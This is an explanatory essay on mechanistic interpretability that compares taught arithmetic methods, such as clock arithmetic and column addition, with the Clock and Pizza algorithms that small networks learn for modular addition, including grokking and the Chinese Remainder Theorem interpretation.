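# Do human teaching metaphors predict the algorithms neural networks learn?

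## What is being compared: taught methods and learned algorithms

Neural networks learn arithmetic from questions and answers, without instructions for working out the answers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute, have worked out some of the algorithms that networks learn. Teachers give people pictures and routines for the same tasks, such as a clock face for sums that wrap round, columns and carries for adding long numbers, and Euclid's algorithm for common divisors. These are all taught methods, and a picture such as the clock face is also a teaching metaphor. Anyone can look up a taught method before examining a network, so it would be useful to know how often it resembles the algorithm the network learned.

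Modular addition, in which sums wrap round at a fixed number called the modulus, shows why the question arises. Hours wrap round at 12, so a meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours ends at 1. Each hour is a turn of 30° on a clock face, so you can find the end time by adding a turn of 90° to a turn of 300° and reading where the hand points. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) explains modular addition this way, then describes a small network, first analysed by Nanda and colleagues, that works in much the same way, by placing numbers on circles and adding their angles.

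Someone who knew about clock faces could perhaps have predicted that the network would use a circle, but schools also teach a method without one: 10 + 3 is 13, take away 12, and 1 is left. Circles are also part of the mathematics of numbers that wrap round, so the teacher and the network may have arrived at them separately. People who learned from a clock face may not still picture one when they work out when a meeting ends.

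### Taught, mental and formal methods

Saying that a network "adds like a human" can mean that it uses the method schools teach or the method people use in their heads. Some of what looks human is just the formal mathematics of the task, which determines the right answer to every sum but not how to find it. For example, a memorised table of answers and a clock both satisfy the definition of addition modulo 12.

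Children use more varied mental methods than they are taught. For about fifteen years, psychologists accepted a model in which first and second graders add by counting up from the larger number, so that a child faced with 3 + 6 thinks "6, 7, 8, 9". As the model predicts, solution times rose linearly with the smaller number, in both Europe and North America, for groups and for individual children. But Siegler (1988), in *Transitions in Strategy Choices*, calls the model wrong. In a study the year before, he had measured solution times and collected children's accounts of how they added. The children reported five strategies, and most used at least three. They counted up from the larger number on only 36% of trials. The model accounted for 86% of the variance in solution times on those trials, but for less than 40% with each of the other strategies. Averaging the data had hidden this mixture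 of strategies. Siegler and his colleagues found similar mixtures in several other skills, including telling the time.

Children can also discover a method without being taught it. Siegler and a graduate student, Eric Jenkins, chose four- and five-year-olds who showed no sign of knowing how to add by counting up from the larger number, and gave them seven problems a day for about thirty sessions. Seven of the nine children discovered the strategy. Sums such as 24 + 3, which are tedious to count from one, raised the strategy's share of counting trials from 15% to 65% within two sessions. Some children insisted that they had counted from one even when they had audibly started at the larger number.

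Pupils often learn a different written procedure from the one they are taught, even though the school routine is explicit. VanLehn (1985), in *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences*, points out that American pupils meet subtraction in about ten lessons spread over three years, mostly as worked examples and exercises with very little explanatory text, so they have to infer the procedure. Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977), in *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, found that students follow procedures remarkably well, but that the procedures are often wrong. A pupil who takes the smaller digit from the larger in every column, whichever is on top, will answer 14222 to 15300 − 9522, instead of 5778. Brown and colleagues call a consistent fault of this kind a bug. VanLehn reports 76 different bugs in subtraction alone, from the work of thousands of students, and some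 of these appeared and disappeared within a single test.

The taught method is therefore an idealisation even of what people do. It is still the better first guess about what a network does, because it is public and exact, whereas a mental strategy takes a research programme to establish. But a network that departs from the taught method may still be doing what people do. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, see a difference from human cognition in how language models run several unlike mechanisms in parallel. The children Siegler studied also had several mechanisms, but in his model they choose one at a time.

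The linguist George Lakoff and the cognitive scientist Rafael Núñez look for the roots of arithmetic in everyday experiences that are more basic than any method. In *A Brief Introduction to the Cognitive Science of the Embodied Mind*, a chapter of their book *Where Mathematics Comes From* (2000), they argue that most everyday mathematical understanding is unconscious, does not take the form of proofs from axioms, and does not always come from instruction. They say it relies on conceptual metaphors, which carry patterns of inference from a concrete domain to an abstract one. In a contribution to the website Edge, Lakoff gives the simplest cases, in which adding is putting things in a pile and subtracting is taking away. The book traces arithmetic to four such experiences: collecting objects, assembling larger objects from smaller ones, measuring with a stick, and moving along a path.

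A conceptual metaphor is a claim about minds, whereas a teaching metaphor is a device that a teacher chooses, and the two may differ. But Lakoff and Núñez's idea that inferences about a picture carry over to the mathematics still applies to teaching metaphors. On a clock face, for example, turning the hand three hours and then four leaves it where turning it seven would, and turning it twelve returns it to where it started. Because a picture supports such inferences, it can serve as a hypothesis about an algorithm. The theory is less secure as psychology, and Lakoff and Núñez concede that they cannot offer the range of evidence for mathematics that exists for metaphors in everyday language.

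### The parts of a transformer

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Beckmann and Queloz explain this architecture by following a single token (a word, part of a word or a number) through it.

The network first turns each token into a long list of numbers, its *embedding*, which can be pictured as a point in a space of many dimensions. At this stage the token 7 has the same embedding in every sum. The embedding starts the token's *residual stream*, a running record to which a series of blocks adds information. Each block has two layers. The *attention* layer copies information from the streams of earlier tokens into the current one. In a sum such as 27 + 35, it brings both numbers to the position that has to produce the answer. The *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron) layer works within one token's stream at a time, combining what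 is already there and adding what the network has stored in its weights. After the last block, the network converts the stream into *logits*, one raw score for each token that could come next. A small network for sums modulo 12 needs only twelve logits, one per possible answer, and its output is the answer with the highest score.

Training sets the strengths of all these connections, and nobody assigns a job to any part. A *circuit* is the set of parts and connections that carries out a given computation. Describing the circuit for addition means saying which attention heads (the separate units inside an attention layer) fetch the digits, which MLP layers combine them, and what quantity passes from one to the next.

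### Probes, ablations and patching

A *probe* is a simple model that researchers train to read a chosen quantity from a network's internal activity. If a probe can predict from the residual stream whether the units column of a sum produces a carry, even for sums it was not trained on, then the residual stream contains that information. This does not show that the network uses it. The two digits determine the carry, so a probe can find it in almost any rich record of the digits.

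Beckmann and Queloz discuss the same gap with an example from the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues found a feature in the model that was active for the Golden Gate Bridge across languages and in images. The feature could still be a mere correlate, but an intervention provided better evidence. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model generated text identifying itself as the bridge instead of as an AI without a body.

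*Ablation* is the bluntest intervention. The researcher removes a part, usually by setting its activity to zero or to an average value, and checks what the network can no longer do. Zhong and colleagues use a related method called circle isolation, in which they keep two dimensions of the embedding at a time, discard the rest, and check which sums still come out right. A collapse in performance shows that the network relied on the missing part, but not what that part was computing. If performance holds up, the result is harder to interpret, because another part may do the same job.

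In *patching*, the researcher runs the network on two inputs and copies a piece of internal activity from one run into the other. For example, 27 + 35 has a carry and 21 + 35 does not. If a certain piece of activity represents the carry, then copying it from the first run into the second should raise the second answer by exactly ten, from 56 to 66. Any other result counts against the hypothesis. Among these methods, patching comes closest to testing a claim about a particular quantity, but someone has to propose the quantity first, and a taught method might help with that.

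### Three levels of match

A taught method can match a network's learned algorithm in how it represents numbers, which intermediate quantities it computes, or the order of its steps.

The *representation* is the form in which the network holds a number. Comparing it with a clock face means checking whether the network places numbers on a circle. A network stores positions as coordinates, and on a circle of radius 1 centred at zero, the coordinates of each position are the cosine and sine of its angle. An internal representation of this kind is called a Fourier feature. Zhong and colleagues write the angle for a number *a* as 2π*ka*/*p*, where *p* is the modulus and *k* is a whole number. An everyday clock has *p* = 12 and *k* = 1, which puts each hour next to its neighbours. With *k* = 5, the hand would jump 150° per hour and still visit all twelve positions before repeating. A strict reading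 of the clock face predicts *k* = 1, while a looser reading predicts only that the numbers lie on some circle.

*Intermediate quantities* are the values a method produces between the question and the answer, such as the carry in column addition. A network could hold the digits of a number separately, as they are written on squared paper, without ever computing a carry.

Two methods can differ in the *order of steps* even when everything else is the same. Brown and colleagues describe two ways of adding long numbers by hand, both of which use digits, column sums and carries. In the standard method, the pupil works from right to left and includes each carry in the next column. In the other, the pupil works from left to right, writes any carries below the answer, and adds them in a second round. In a transformer, a later layer can use the results of an earlier one but not the reverse. A network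 that follows the standard method should therefore compute the units carry before the tens digit.

For five common tasks the taught methods predict the following.

| Task | Taught method | Representation | Intermediate quantities | Order of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition (10 + 3 on a 12-hour clock) | Clock face | Position on a circle that closes at the modulus | The combined turn, without the ordinary sum 13 | Find the first number, turn by the second, read off the result |
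| Ordinary addition (27 + 35) | Column addition | Separate digits, each with its place | Column sums and carries | Right to left |
| Long multiplication (27 × 35) | Rows of partial products | Separate digits, each with its place | Single-digit products, carries, one row per digit of the multiplier | One row at a time from the right, then add the rows |
| Greatest common divisor (48 and 18) | Euclid's algorithm | Whole quantities, without their prime factors | Remainders: 12, 6, 0 | Divide, keep the remainder, repeat until it is 0 |
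| Calendar questions (five months after October) | Counting round a ring of months | Position on a ring of 12 months or 7 weekdays | The months passed on the way | Start at the named month, step forward, go from December to January |

Most of these tasks have more than one taught method, so a claim that teaching predicts the learned algorithm has to specify which method. Many pupils learn to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers by splitting both into primes: 48 is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 and 18 is 2 × 3 × 3, so they share 2 × 3, or 6. If a network used this method, we would expect to find prime factors inside it, whereas with Euclid's algorithm we would expect remainders. To find the month five months after October, one can also number the months, add 5 to 10, and subtract 12 to get 3, which is March.

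### What counts as a prediction

With several taught methods and three levels at which to compare them, researchers can nearly always find some resemblance after examining a network. To test a prediction, they have to make it before they examine the network's internals and compare it with rival predictions that could fit better.

Research on pupils' errors sets a demanding standard. *Repair Theory* (Brown and VanLehn, 1980) holds that saying a child has a certain bug means predicting both which problems the child will get wrong and the digits of the wrong answers. BUGGY, a computer game that Brown and colleagues built for teachers, shows that a rule can fit several wrong answers and still fail to predict the next one. The program simulates a pupil with a bug, and teachers give it sums until they think they have found the bug. One team saw 17 + 5 = 13 and, after a few similar sums, decided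 that the pupil adds the carry to the units digit whenever a column passes 9. Under this rule, 7 + 5 is 12, and adding the carried 1 to the 2 gives 3 in the units column. The team then had to answer new sums as the pupil would. For 21 + 39 their rule gives 51, but the pupil's answer was 15. Adding up all the digits in each sum gives both 13 and 15.

There are three rival hypotheses about how a network does modular addition. If it had only memorised its training examples, it would fail on sums left out of training. If it added in the ordinary way and then subtracted the modulus, it would have to represent 13 as an intermediate step in computing 10 + 3 modulo 12, and replacing that 13 with a 14 should change its answer from 1 to 2. Under the clock-face hypothesis, the network represents only a combined turn, which is the same for 10 + 3 as for 8 + 5, so there is no 13 to replace.

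A correct guess also counts for more if its prior was low, meaning that it seemed unlikely before anyone looked at the network. If the input arrives one digit at a time, the guess that the network holds digits separately is very likely to be right anyway, so confirming it counts for little. Confirming that the network works out the units before the tens counts for more, because that guess could easily have been wrong.

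## Modular addition: the clock face and the circuit in the weights

Researchers have worked out the learned algorithm for modular addition more completely than for almost any other task. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a small transformer on sums modulo 113 and traced its computation from the embeddings to the logits. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a paper on modular multiplication, treats the algorithm for addition as "fully reverse-engineered". The network adds angles, as the clock face would suggest, but it uses five circles at once, and none of them has the numbers in clock-face order. It finds the answer by scoring all 113 candidates.

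### Grokking

A network can memorise sums long before it learns to add. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported this delay in *Grokking*. They trained small transformers on part of the table for an operation, such as addition or division modulo 97, and tested them on the rest. One network, trained on half of the division table, got almost all its training examples right within a thousand steps. It improved very little on the other half before step 100,000, and took close to a million steps to do as well there. The paper calls this late generalisation *grokking*.

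Power and colleagues gave the network each number as a separate symbol, with no digits and nothing to show that 5 comes between 4 and 6. They compare the task to a sudoku. A pupil taught with a clock face can already count, but the network has to learn any order among the numbers from the sums alone.

Nanda and colleagues also used separate symbols. Their network receives *a*, *b* and an equals sign, and produces its answer at the equals sign. It has one attention layer with four heads, followed by an MLP layer with 512 neurons. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs, and they trained on 30% of them, about 3,830, for 40,000 epochs (passes through the training set). The network soon got every training sum right, but its accuracy on the remaining pairs approached 100% only after about 10,000 epochs. It was then answering nearly 9,000 sums that were not in its training set, which memorisation cannot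 explain.

The training included *weight decay*, which constantly pulls all the weights towards zero and so favours solutions with small weights. Power and colleagues had found that it more than halved the number of examples a network needed, compared with most other changes they tried. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok modular addition without weight decay or another form of regularisation (a constraint that discourages complicated solutions).

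### The algorithm, step by step

Nanda and colleagues called the algorithm Fourier multiplication. Zhong and colleagues later named it the Clock algorithm, which became the usual name. The algorithm has four steps.

The embedding of each number *a* places it on five circles. Its coordinates on each circle are the Fourier features cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is the circle's frequency. The five values of *k*, called *key frequencies*, are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At *k* = 14, each number is 14/113 of a full turn, or about 45°, beyond the one before. Each number has its own embedding, so the network can store the coordinates for all 113 numbers without calculating any cosines.

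**Adding the angles.** The network needs the point for *a* + *b*, and two identities from school trigonometry give its coordinates:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

Every term on the right multiplies something that depends on *a* by something that depends on *b*. Multiplying is the hard step, because most of a transformer's operations are weighted sums. Attention is one way to do it, since a head scales whatever it copies from a token by its attention weight on that token. In this network, each head's attention weight on *a* is a wave in *a* and *b* at a single frequency. In two of the four heads, the copied content is mostly a wave at the same frequency, so scaling it by the attention weight gives products of the required kind. The other two heads mainly amplify the embeddings. The MLP neurons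 produce the rest of the products.

**Scoring the candidates.** For each possible answer *c*, the network computes cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). In the picture of the circle, this means turning back by *c* from the point for *a* + *b* and checking how close that comes to the starting position. The cosine is 1 if it comes back exactly, which happens only when *c* is the right answer, and less than 1 otherwise. A third identity makes the score easy to compute:

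cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

Each logit belongs to one fixed *c*, so cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) are constants that the network can store in its output weights. The network then only has to compute a weighted sum of two numbers it already has.

Each of the five circles gives every candidate a score. The network adds each candidate's five scores and outputs the candidate with the highest total.

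The angles for 100 and 20 add up to the same position as the angles for 3 and 4, without any step that checks whether the sum has passed 113.

### A worked example: 5 + 4 modulo 7

NRICH, a mathematics education project at the University of Cambridge, teaches modular addition in a lesson called *Clock arithmetic*. Pupils wrap a number line into a circle with seven positions, 0 to 6, and find that 4 + 5 comes to 2.

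The Clock algorithm computes 5 + 4 mod 7 by adding angles. On a circle of frequency 1, each number is 360°/7, or about 51.4°, past the previous one, so 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. These angles add up to 462.9°, which is a full turn plus 102.9°, the position of 2.

The network works with coordinates instead of angles. The coordinates of 5 are (−0.22, −0.97) and those of 4 are (−0.90, −0.43). For their sum, the first identity gives a cosine of (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22, and the second gives a sine of (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) = 0.97. These are the coordinates of 2.

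Each candidate's score depends only on its distance from 2 around the circle. The table gives the scores on circles of frequency 1, 2 and 3. Frequencies 4, 5 and 6 add nothing new because they are mirror images of 3, 2 and 1.

| Candidate | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (right answer) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 0 and 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
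| 5 and 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

With only the first circle, the right answer scores 1 and the highest wrong score is 0.62. With all three circles, the right answer scores 3, the maximum of 1 on each. Every wrong answer scores −0.5 because it does well on one circle and badly on the other two. Physicists call this interference, where waves reinforce each other where their peaks line up and cancel elsewhere.

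### Why the network needs several circles

With 113 numbers, a single circle barely separates the right answer from its rivals. On the circle with *k* = 14, a candidate 8 away from the right answer scores 0.998, because 8 × 14 is 112, one step short of a full turn of 113. Nanda and colleagues show how adding the scores from other circles separates them. At *k* = 35 the same candidate scores −0.990, which cancels nearly all of its score from the first circle. A candidate 16 away scores 0.99 and 0.96 on those two circles, but its score at *k* = 52 is clearly negative. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its closest rival about 2.6, whereas on any single circle the gap between the right answer and its closest rival is less than 0.002.

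The cancellation is perfect only when a network uses every frequency. The modulus 113 has 56 different frequencies, and a network that used them all would give the right answer a score of 56 and every other candidate −0.5. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network with no attention layer on the complete addition table modulo 23. Each of its 512 neurons settled on one frequency, and together they covered all 11 available frequencies. A single neuron's signal is noisy, and the network gets a reliable answer only because the errors of neurons with the same frequency cancel, which He and colleagues compare to a majority vote.

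### Four lines of evidence

Nanda and colleagues first looked for waves using a Fourier transform, which breaks a list of numbers down into waves and measures the strength of each. In the embeddings, they found appreciable strength at only six of the 56 frequencies, and the later layers make significant use of five of those. The same pattern recurs throughout the network. For example, the attention of one head is periodic with *k* = 35, and the activity of one neuron with *k* = 42. The pattern is very unlikely to have arisen by chance, but it has the same weakness as a successful probe, because it shows that the network has circles without showing that the network adds angles on them.

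The second line of evidence is that the MLP's activity closely matches the identity for the cosine of a sum, cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*). Nanda and colleagues measured how the part of the activity that feeds the *k* = 14 cosine in the output depends on *a* and *b*. They found 44.6 cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − 43.6 sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*), so the two products have nearly equal strength, as in the identity. Across all five frequencies, the cosine or sine of the summed angle accounted for 93.2% to 98.2% of the variance in the corresponding activity.

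Nanda and colleagues then compared the algorithm with the network's whole output, which has 113 logits for each of the 12,769 pairs, or about 1.4 million in all. A formula with five adjustable numbers, one weight for each key frequency's cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), explained 95% of the logits' variance. Replacing the network's logits with the formula's values lowered the loss (the measure of error used in training) on unseen sums from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. There is no reason to expect a memorised table to fit such a formula. The fit is also more specific evidence for the algorithm than the discovery of circles, because a network can use the same circles differently, as in the Pizza algorithm.

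Third, most neurons use only one circle. For 433 of the 512 neurons, or 84.6%, waves and products of waves at a single key frequency explain more than 85% of the variance in activity. These neurons also contribute to the output mainly at their own frequency. For example, the 44 neurons in the *k* = 14 group contribute almost nothing except waves with *k* = 14. The network is therefore running five clocks side by side, with little exchange between them until the final addition. The other 79 neurons fit this description less well.

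The last evidence comes from interventions. Removing any one of the key frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%. Nanda and colleagues also erased the ten directions in the MLP's activity that carry the cosines and sines of the summed angles. The loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

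They also replaced the activity of the 433 single-frequency neurons with the values their formulas predict. The loss rose by only 3% and accuracy did not change. This is better evidence than an ordinary ablation, because the network kept working with values the researchers had calculated from their hypothesis.

### How the circuit replaces the memorised sums

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the key frequencies, they could go back through the training run and measure when the network began to use them. For one measure, they removed the key frequencies from the logits and computed the loss on the training sums. This should raise the loss if the answers come from the circles, but have little effect on memorised answers, which should be spread over many frequencies.

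For the first 1,400 epochs, removing the key frequencies made little difference, so the network was memorising. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400 the effect of removing them grew, although the ordinary training and test losses hardly moved. The network was building its circles and relying on them for sums it had already memorised. From about epoch 9,400 to 14,000, weight decay removed the memorised answers, which needed larger weights than the circles did, and performance on unseen sums suddenly improved only at this stage. He and colleagues also divide grokking into three stages, with memorisation followed by two stages of generalisation in which weight decay prunes and refines what the network has learned.

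A network may therefore use more than one algorithm partway through training. At epoch 5,000, this network was partly a lookup table and partly a set of clocks, but the clocks could not be detected from its test scores.

### Other networks

Four more networks, which differed from the first only in their random starting weights, learned the same algorithm. Each used three or four key frequencies, which varied between networks. Nanda and colleagues also changed the amount of training data, added a second layer, and tried the moduli 53 and 109. Every network they trained with weight decay used some version of the algorithm if it generalised.

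The cosine formula fit some networks less well than others. One network, trained on 80% of the pairs, used only two key frequencies, and the formula explained just 63.9% of the variance in its logits. Three networks trained with light dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training) used eight or nine frequencies, and the formula explained between 71% and 74% of the variance. These networks still got more than 99% of unseen sums right, so the formula leaves out much of what they were doing.

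### Comparison with the classroom clock

Read loosely, the clock face correctly predicts that the numbers lie on some circle. It also correctly predicts that the network computes a combined turn as an intermediate quantity, which Nanda and colleagues were able to locate, measure and remove. The second prediction is the more impressive success, because a network could have had circular embeddings and done something else with them.

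The strict reading, with neighbouring numbers next to each other as on an everyday clock, is wrong for this network because none of its five circles has *k* = 1. Nanda and colleagues list the key frequencies of 32 networks in all, and *k* = 1 appears in three of the lists, always alongside several other frequencies. It would appear about as often if each network's frequencies were random.

If you multiply every number by 14 and reduce modulo 113, every correct sum is still correct. A network that receives the numbers as unrelated symbols therefore can't distinguish the order 0, 1, 2, 3 from the order 0, 14, 28, 42, even with the complete addition table. He and colleagues found that the random starting weights determine which frequencies the trained network uses. People put 1 next to 2 on a clock face because they can already count. The mismatch in frequency therefore comes more from how researchers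 present the numbers than from how the network adds them.

The network departs further from the clock face by using several circles. The minute hand is the closest equivalent on a real clock, because it separates times that the hour hand leaves close together. But it always points to 12 on whole hours, and lessons on modular sums do without it. Pupils need only one circle because they can see which of twelve marks the hand is pointing at. The network has to score the right answer clearly above 112 others, and a single circle gives the nearest ones almost the same score.

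The network's way of reading the answer has no counterpart in the clock lesson. A pupil reads the one number where the hand stops, whereas the network computes a score for every possible answer on every circle and adds up the scores, so that the wrong answers cancel out.

The network's order of steps matches the lesson's only in outline. In NRICH's lesson, the first number is a place on the circle and "+2" is a movement two places clockwise. The network turns both numbers into places on the circle and combines them in one operation. It skips the positions between the first number and the answer, which a pupil may well count through.

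The clock face only loosely describes what pupils do in the lesson. One question asks which day comes 31 days after a Monday. In the solutions NRICH published, some pupils drew a diagram or counted clockwise round a clock with seven positions. Others subtracted four whole weeks, or divided 31 by 7 and used the remainder, neither of which requires a circle.

### Did anyone predict it?

Nanda, who reverse-engineered the network, had not predicted the algorithm. By his own account, he did not understand it until he had worked it out from the weights, and he did nothing to steer the network towards it. His paper describes the algorithm in terms of rotations and Fourier transforms. Zhong and colleagues later compared it to a clock, when they already knew what the network did, so the comparison explains the algorithm after the fact.

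Even a guess made just before Nanda's analysis would have deserved only limited credit for the circle, because Power and colleagues had already plotted the output weights of a network trained on modular addition and found the numbers arranged in a ring. Neighbours on their ring differ by 8. A circle of frequency 12 would look like this at their modulus of 97, since 8 × 12 is 96, one short of a full turn. Their plot was evidence for the looser reading of the clock face and against the strict one. It didn't show how the network adds, so the clock face would still have been useful for predicting that. Nanda has mentioned a friend who came up with the algorithm independently while exploring grokking, so it was possible to think of it in advance.

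Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, looked for the algorithm in a very different network. They trained a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing random noise. The letters A to W stood for the numbers 0 to 22, and the model had to draw the letter for the sum of two others. The researchers used the trigonometric identities to work out which products to look for, and the model's architecture to choose where to look. When each letter had one fixed image, they found the products at the point where attention passes its results to the next layer, at four frequencies, 1, 3, 7 and 9. The identities accounted for 93% to 96% of the variance in the relevant activity at three of these frequencies, and for 87% to 88% at *k* = 7. The hypothesis came from earlier work on transformers, so its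 success is evidence that the algorithm recurs across kinds of network. It supports the clock face only to the extent that the clock face describes the same algorithm.

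## Different circuits for the same modular sum

Networks that learn modular addition usually put the numbers on circles, but they may not all combine the numbers in the same way. Zhong and colleagues trained two kinds of transformer on sums modulo 59. One kind added angles, like the network that Nanda and colleagues analysed, while the other used the midpoint between the two numbers, which is not how anyone teaches clock arithmetic. A group centred on McGill University has since argued that both kinds run the same algorithm. The dispute is partly about what happens inside the networks and partly about how much two procedures must differ to count as separate algorithms.

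### The Pizza algorithm

There are 59 × 59 = 3,481 sums modulo 59, and Zhong and colleagues trained their networks on 80% of them. One was a standard one-layer transformer, much like Nanda's. In the other, they set every attention weight to 1, so the attention layer could add the content of the two tokens but could not supply the products that the Clock algorithm needs. This network still learned to answer every sum correctly.

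The network with constant attention places both numbers on a circle, as in the Clock algorithm, but then averages the two points. The standard formulas for adding two cosines or two sines give the midpoint:

cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2))

The part in the second pair of brackets is a point on the circle at half the summed angle, so it depends only on *a* + *b*. The factor in front of it depends only on *a* − *b*, and its size is the midpoint's distance from the centre. On a 12-hour clock, for example:

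| Sum | Answer | Angles of the two numbers | Direction of the midpoint | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 6 | 1 | 210° and 180° | 195° | 0.97 |
| 8 + 5 | 1 | 240° and 150° | 195° | 0.71 |
| 10 + 3 | 1 | 300° and 90° | 15° | 0.26 |
| 7 + 1 | 8 | 210° and 30° | none | 0 |
| 8 + 2 | 10 | 240° and 60° | none | 0 |

The pairs that add up to 1 all have midpoints on one line through the centre, because 15° and 195° are opposite directions. Each of the twelve answers has its own line, and the points closest to each line form two opposite slices of the circle, hence the name Pizza.

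The network has to double the angle to get from the line to the answer. Twice 15° is 30°, the position of 1, and twice 195° is 390°, which is also 30° after a full turn. Absolute values can do this approximately, because |cos(*t*)| − |sin(*t*)| is close to cos(2*t*) for any angle *t*. If the midpoint is at (*x*, *y*), then |*x*| − |*y*| is roughly the cosine of the doubled angle and (|*x* + *y*| − |*x* − *y*|)/√2 is roughly its sine, both multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre. For 8 + 5, the midpoint is (−0.68, −0.18) and the two formulas give 0.50 and 0.26, a direction of about 27°. For 10 + 3, they give 0.18 and 0.09, which is the same direction with a little over a third of the magnitude.

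The MLP layer can easily compute absolute values. Its neurons apply a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so one neuron for *x* and another for −*x* add up to |*x*|. The network then compares the result with each candidate *c*, as the Clock algorithm does, and the score is approximately

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

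This is the Clock algorithm's score multiplied by a factor that shrinks to zero as *a* and *b* approach opposite sides of the circle.

The sums 7 + 1 and 8 + 2 have different answers, but both midpoints are at the centre, so the network can't distinguish them in later steps. With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite ones give only a faint signal. Using several circles helps, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the embedding, the constant-attention network got 32.8% of sums right. With three circles, it got 91.4% right, and the network with learned attention got all of them right. Each of the three main circles in the constant-attention network also had a companion circle, on which nearly opposite numbers became neighbours. By the end of training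 the companions mattered little, since removing them lowered accuracy only to 99.7%.

Zhong and colleagues also traced the algorithm through the weights of a similar network with no attention layer. In that network, 44 neurons process one of the circles, and each applies ReLU to its own weighted sum of *x* and *y*. Their combined effect on one output coordinate closely follows 8 cos(2*t* + 2), where *t* is the direction of the midpoint in radians. This wave completes two cycles each time *t* makes a full turn, so the neurons do double the angle, though they combine many overlapping pieces instead of using two simple formulas. A theoretical paper, *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025), constructs ReLU networks for the task by hand, and their embedding weights also resemble the Pizza algorithm's.

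### Telling the Pizza from the Clock

A network's score for the right answer should depend on *a* − *b* if it uses the Pizza algorithm, but not if it uses the Clock algorithm. Zhong and colleagues measured this with *distance irrelevance*, which is near 0 when *a* − *b* determines the score and near 1 when it has no effect. The network with constant attention had a distance irrelevance of 0.17, and the one with learned attention had 0.85.

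The researchers also compared how the scores respond to small changes in each number's embedding. If a network only averages two points, it makes no difference which of them moves, but if it multiplies their coordinates, the effect of moving one depends on where the other is. On a scale where 100% means identical responses, the constant-attention network reached 99.4% and the learned-attention network 33.4%. When the researchers isolated one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's scores, and the Clock formula about 75%.

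Zhong and colleagues mixed constant and learned attention in varying proportions to find where networks change from one algorithm to the other. In networks of width 128 (the number of coordinates in the residual stream), the algorithm changed sharply from the Pizza to the Clock as the share of learned attention rose. Across widths from 32 to 512, wider networks needed a larger share of learned attention to learn the Clock. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the extra width, which they say makes the MLP layer more capable but helps attention less because each attention weight is still a single number.

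This suggested that a wide enough network might learn the Pizza algorithm even with fully learned attention. After several tries at width 1,024, the researchers trained a network that did, and its distance irrelevance was 0.156. Some networks near the boundary may use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

Removing attention does not always produce a Pizza. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks without attention on sums modulo 31. Their distance irrelevance was about 0.98, well within the Clock range. These networks received the two numbers side by side. Zhong and colleagues also found very high distance irrelevance when they placed the two embeddings side by side instead of adding them. So the Pizza probably arises because a network first adds the two points, which leaves it with only their midpoint.

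### The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They were defending the *universality hypothesis*, the idea that networks trained on related tasks arrive at similar internal solutions. Zhong's results had looked like a counterexample. They trained MLPs and transformers with one to four layers, and describe all of them as using an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem.

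The exact theorem applies when the modulus is a product of whole numbers that share no factors, such as 91 = 7 × 13. Every number from 0 to 90 then has its own pair of remainders when divided by 7 and 13, so you can find 58 + 43 modulo 91 from the remainders alone. Dividing 58 and 43 by 7 leaves 2 and 1, which add up to 3. Dividing them by 13 leaves 6 and 4, which add up to 10. The only number from 0 to 90 with remainders 3 and 10 is 10, which matches the direct calculation, since 58 + 43 = 101 is 10 more than 91.

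Circles can represent these remainders. On a circle of frequency 13, each number is 13/91, or a seventh, of a turn beyond the one before, so the 91 numbers share seven positions, one for each remainder on division by 7. Similarly, a circle of frequency 7 has thirteen positions, one for each remainder on division by 13. Each circle narrows the answer down to a set of numbers with the same remainder, called a *coset*, and only the right answer is in both sets.

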